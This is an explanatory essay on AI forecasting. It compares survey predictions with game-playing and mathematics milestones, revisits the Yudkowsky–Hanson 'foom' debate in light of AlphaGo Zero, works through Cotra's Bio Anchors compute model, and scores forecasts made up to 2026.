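Compute would probably be sufficient. If a developer spread KataGo's training compute over 50,000 games of 200 moves, each move would get 2 × 10^14 FLOP, enough for about 12,500 simulations with AlphaGo Zero's smaller network. It is unclear whether a network could learn enough from so few games, however thoroughly it searched each position. Byrnes's objection to imagined practice could also apply, because the survey doesn't specify whether continuations explored in a search count as games.

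Other milestones from 2016 show how misleading the expected order was:

| Milestone | Even chance by | Nearest evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2023 | EfficientZero V2 beats a human tester in about three fifths of games after nearly two hours |
| Play a random new computer game as well as a novice within ten minutes | 2028 | GPT-6 Astra needs fewer moves than people in ARC-AGI-3's new games |
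| Beat the best Go players after the same number of games | 2034 | KataGo used 84 times as many games |
| Regularly prove publishable theorems, and choose which theorems to prove | 2059 | AI has proved famous conjectures, but people chose most of the problems |

The researchers expected AI to learn Go from little data about 26 years before it could do the mathematics. Developers built systems that could do the mathematics without matching human sample efficiency, by pretraining them on human writing and having them practise on problems that a program could check. A forecaster who assumed that AI needed human-like sample efficiency first would have predicted the mathematics decades too late.

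The exact years are not very reliable, because small changes in wording moved them a lot. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents asked for the year when the probability would reach a given level put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation.

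### What AlphaGo Zero showed about general AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about whether AI would go "foom", meaning one project's system would improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought this likely, while Hanson expected AI to advance as other industries do, with many teams contributing many parts.

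When Yudkowsky said that progress in Go had confirmed his predictions, Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* on Overcoming Bias. He accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a big advance in one product. But he wrote that big advances are rare, and that most of the value of innovation comes from many small ones, usually made through detailed practice.

Yudkowsky found a stronger example in AlphaGo Zero. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he argued that the program's success without human games showed that people's accumulated skill was worth little. He added that Hanson's view implied a single lab should not pull far ahead, because adapting AI to a new field should take components from many companies, but AlphaGo Zero had one simple design. He also stressed that Go programs had gone from weaker than professionals to far stronger in about two years,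 without any AI improving itself.

Hanson answered that one narrow system built mainly from one simple tool is weak evidence of how complex a broad system has to be. He thought the best evidence would come from broad systems themselves, and the only clear example at the time, the human brain, looked complicated. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he named evidence that could change his mind, including single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

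Language models soon provided the broad systems that Hanson had asked for, and they supported Yudkowsky's view on simplicity. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, compared GPT-2 and GPT-3 to AlphaGo Zero in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. The two language models also combined a simple, standard design with a great deal of compute, and they beat many specialized programs without further training. Hanson was still right that AlphaGo Zero alone was weak evidence, because success at Go does not show that such a simple design works for everything else.

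Yudkowsky's low opinion of accumulated human skill has held up less well, because language models learn from an enormous record of that skill, and AlphaProof imitated human proofs before it practised on its own.

DeepMind's lead in Go did not last. Facebook copied AlphaZero's method, and by 2019 KataGo had reached superhuman strength on fewer than 30 GPUs. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had models near the top of ARC-AGI-3 under one of its two setups. Several companies getting similar results with similar methods looks more like Hanson's picture than like one project far ahead of the rest.

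Self-improvement, the center of the original debate, has only recently become measurable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. This speedup is far from an explosion, but Hanson's side can no longer treat the feedback as hypothetical. AlphaGo Zero could not have settled this point, because it never got better at designing Go programs, only at playing Go.

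### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) and when a developer could afford that much. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra, discusses the method, which most people call Bio Anchors because several of its estimates start from biology. One anchor is the computation in a human brain, and another is all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution.

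For a neural network, the calculation is

training compute = F × H × D, with D = K × P^a

F is the computation the model does per second of experience. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience in one training sample. This is how long the model must act before it receives feedback on its performance. D is the number of samples, which grows with the number of weights P at a rate set by the constants K and a.

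The earlier estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute has the same form, with compute per move in place of F, game length in place of H, and the number of games in place of D.

Now suppose that a model with 10^14 weights, about the number of synapses in a brain, uses 10^15 FLOP per second of experience and needs one sample per weight. These are round numbers for illustration, not Cotra's own. If each sample lasts one second, training takes

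10^15 × 1 × 10^14 = 10^29 FLOP

If the model has to act for a year before it gets any feedback, H is 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, and training takes

10^15 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 10^14 = 3.2 × 10^36 FLOP

The horizon alone changes the answer by a factor of 32 million. To turn the answer into a date, a forecaster needs the growth rate of effective compute, which is the compute available for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The next table starts from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and uses two yearly growth rates, the 3.6-fold rate implied by Cotra's assumptions and the 10.7-fold rate from later measurements.

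| Horizon length | Training compute (FLOP) | Years after GPT-3 at 3.6-fold growth | Years after GPT-3 at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10^29 | 11 | 6 |
| One year | 3.2 × 10^36 | 24 | 13 |

At the slower rate, the choice of horizon moves the date by 13 years. Cotra gave weight to horizons from seconds to years and combined them with the other anchors. According to Epoch AI, she gave the anchors together 90 percent of the weight and left the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

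Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, argues that the horizon made little difference, because the extreme cases roughly cancel and a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date as the full average. This supports the average but doesn't show that the reasoning behind the individual cases was sound, since errors in opposite directions can cancel by luck.

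Game-playing programs show that the horizon, meaning the delay before a model gets feedback, depends on the training method as well as the task. A Go game's result comes after about 200 moves, but AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a target for every move. Language models get a target for every token in pretraining, so they already have most of the skills they need when they start RL on long tasks. The long-horizon case describes a model that must learn nearly everything from feedback that takes a year to arrive, and no developer has trained a leading model that way.

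METR's time horizon, a different measure with a similar name, is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can complete. Astral Codex Ten cites models' current ability to do tasks lasting hours as evidence against Cotra's one-second case. That inference is doubtful, because a model that learned mostly from short samples may still be able to finish a long task.

### How the forecast changed

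Cotra's original median was in the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced the assumed growth rates in Davidson's version with Epoch AI's measurements and got 2030.

Most of the difference came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well, but assumed that better algorithms would make training only 30 percent more efficient each year, when the measured efficiency tripled annually. The retrospective describes a gap of about 12 orders of magnitude between GPT-3's compute and the compute Cotra's model required. Closing that gap takes 22 years at Cotra's growth rate of 3.6-fold a year. Correcting only the algorithmic rate raises growth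 to 8.3-fold a year and shortens the time to 13 years, and correcting everything else shortens it by only about one more year.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist quoted the warning in a critique, arguing that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, which mattered less than the algorithms did. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that were uncertain and could change. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

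Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He expected a new approach to AI to make the compute estimates irrelevant, and thought researchers would find one well before 2050 if existing methods were too slow. No such approach has appeared, and models have kept improving with compute, so Cotra was closer on how progress would happen, though Yudkowsky was closer on how soon.

In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky considered Bio Anchors the best available method. But he wrote in another Cold Takes post that it "acts as if" developers will build AI in one particular way, which they almost certainly won't. He proposed using it to set bounds on the date of transformative AI, not to pinpoint it.

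Some forecasters have since based their estimates on measurements of AI at work instead of comparisons with biology. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate the effective compute needed to automate programming from METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, or how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers. They prefer to use the speedup, partly because nobody knows what time horizon full automation would require. These methods avoid guessing how a brain compares with a neural network, but they still depend on extending recent trends.

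### Faster computers or better programs?

Chess and Go have much longer records than language models, so forecasters can use them to compare the contributions of computing power and algorithms. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained between 49 and 94 percent of the gains in performance across chess, Go and three practical fields including weather forecasting. In chess, factors unrelated to computing power, such as independent improvements in algorithms, explained only 12 percent of the gains.

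They also found that steady improvement took exponentially growing computing power, the same pattern Jones found in Hex. Looking ahead is especially demanding in Go, which has about 130,000 possible positions after one move by each player, compared with 400 in chess.

The 12 percent figure counts only the algorithmic progress that came at a different pace from the growth in computing power, so algorithms may have contributed more than 12 percent of the total. Suppose that chess programs gain 50 Elo points a year, 25 from faster computers and 25 from better algorithms, while computing power doubles every year. Because algorithms and computing power improve together, every program would lie on one straight line on a graph of rating against the logarithm of computing power. Computing power would appear to explain all of the progress, although half came from algorithms.

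Comparing how much compute different methods need for the same result avoids this problem. The table shows the evidence Cotra considered, her assumption, and the later measurement for leading AI models.

| Evidence | Time to halve the compute needed | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Optimization software, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
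| Six fields including game playing, up to 2013 | 13 to 36 months | 1.3- to 1.9-fold |
| Cotra's assumption for transformative AI | 32 months | 1.3-fold |
| Leading AI models, as measured by Epoch AI | 8 months | 3-fold |

Cotra chose a rate near the slow end because, she reasoned, researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score but have to approach transformative AI through proxies. By this logic, progress on games and image tests should have been an upper limit, but leading models improved faster than any of her examples. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to the image test having become easy, so that most of the simple efficiency gains had already been made, while many remained on newer and harder tasks.

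KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in compute over ELF OpenGo was an early sign that large savings can remain after a method first succeeds. But one comparison is not enough to estimate a yearly rate, and some of KataGo's changes worked only for Go. Games therefore supported the idea that forecasters could measure algorithmic progress in units of compute, but forecasters could not infer from them how fast progress would be elsewhere.

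### How recent forecasts scored

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 24, 2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they predicted for six months ahead usually arrived within six to 18 months.

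| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
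| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the survey behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between answering hard test questions and having new ideas.

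Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the older trend and the faster one. He had also read test scores on the wrong scale, by treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent like a rise from 10 to 12 percent, when it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Elo ratings don't have this problem because they are based on odds. Going from 2 to 4 percent roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, and going from 10 to 20 percent multiplies them by 2.25.

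More recent forecasts were not always better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time took people 1.5 hours. Experts and superforecasters expected that length to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it had already reached 3 hours in April. The superforecasters' median date for AI managing eight-hour tasks was 2028 and the experts' was 2030, so superforecasters are no longer always the most cautious group.

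One unexpected acceleration could make most of these forecasts too low at once, so they are not independent tests of anyone's judgement. Todd also counts as correct his prediction, shared by most forecasters, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics and programming tests, where a program can check the answers and models can practise as easily as they do in games. A forecaster who expected the whole economy to change as fast as scores on these tests would have predicted too much change.
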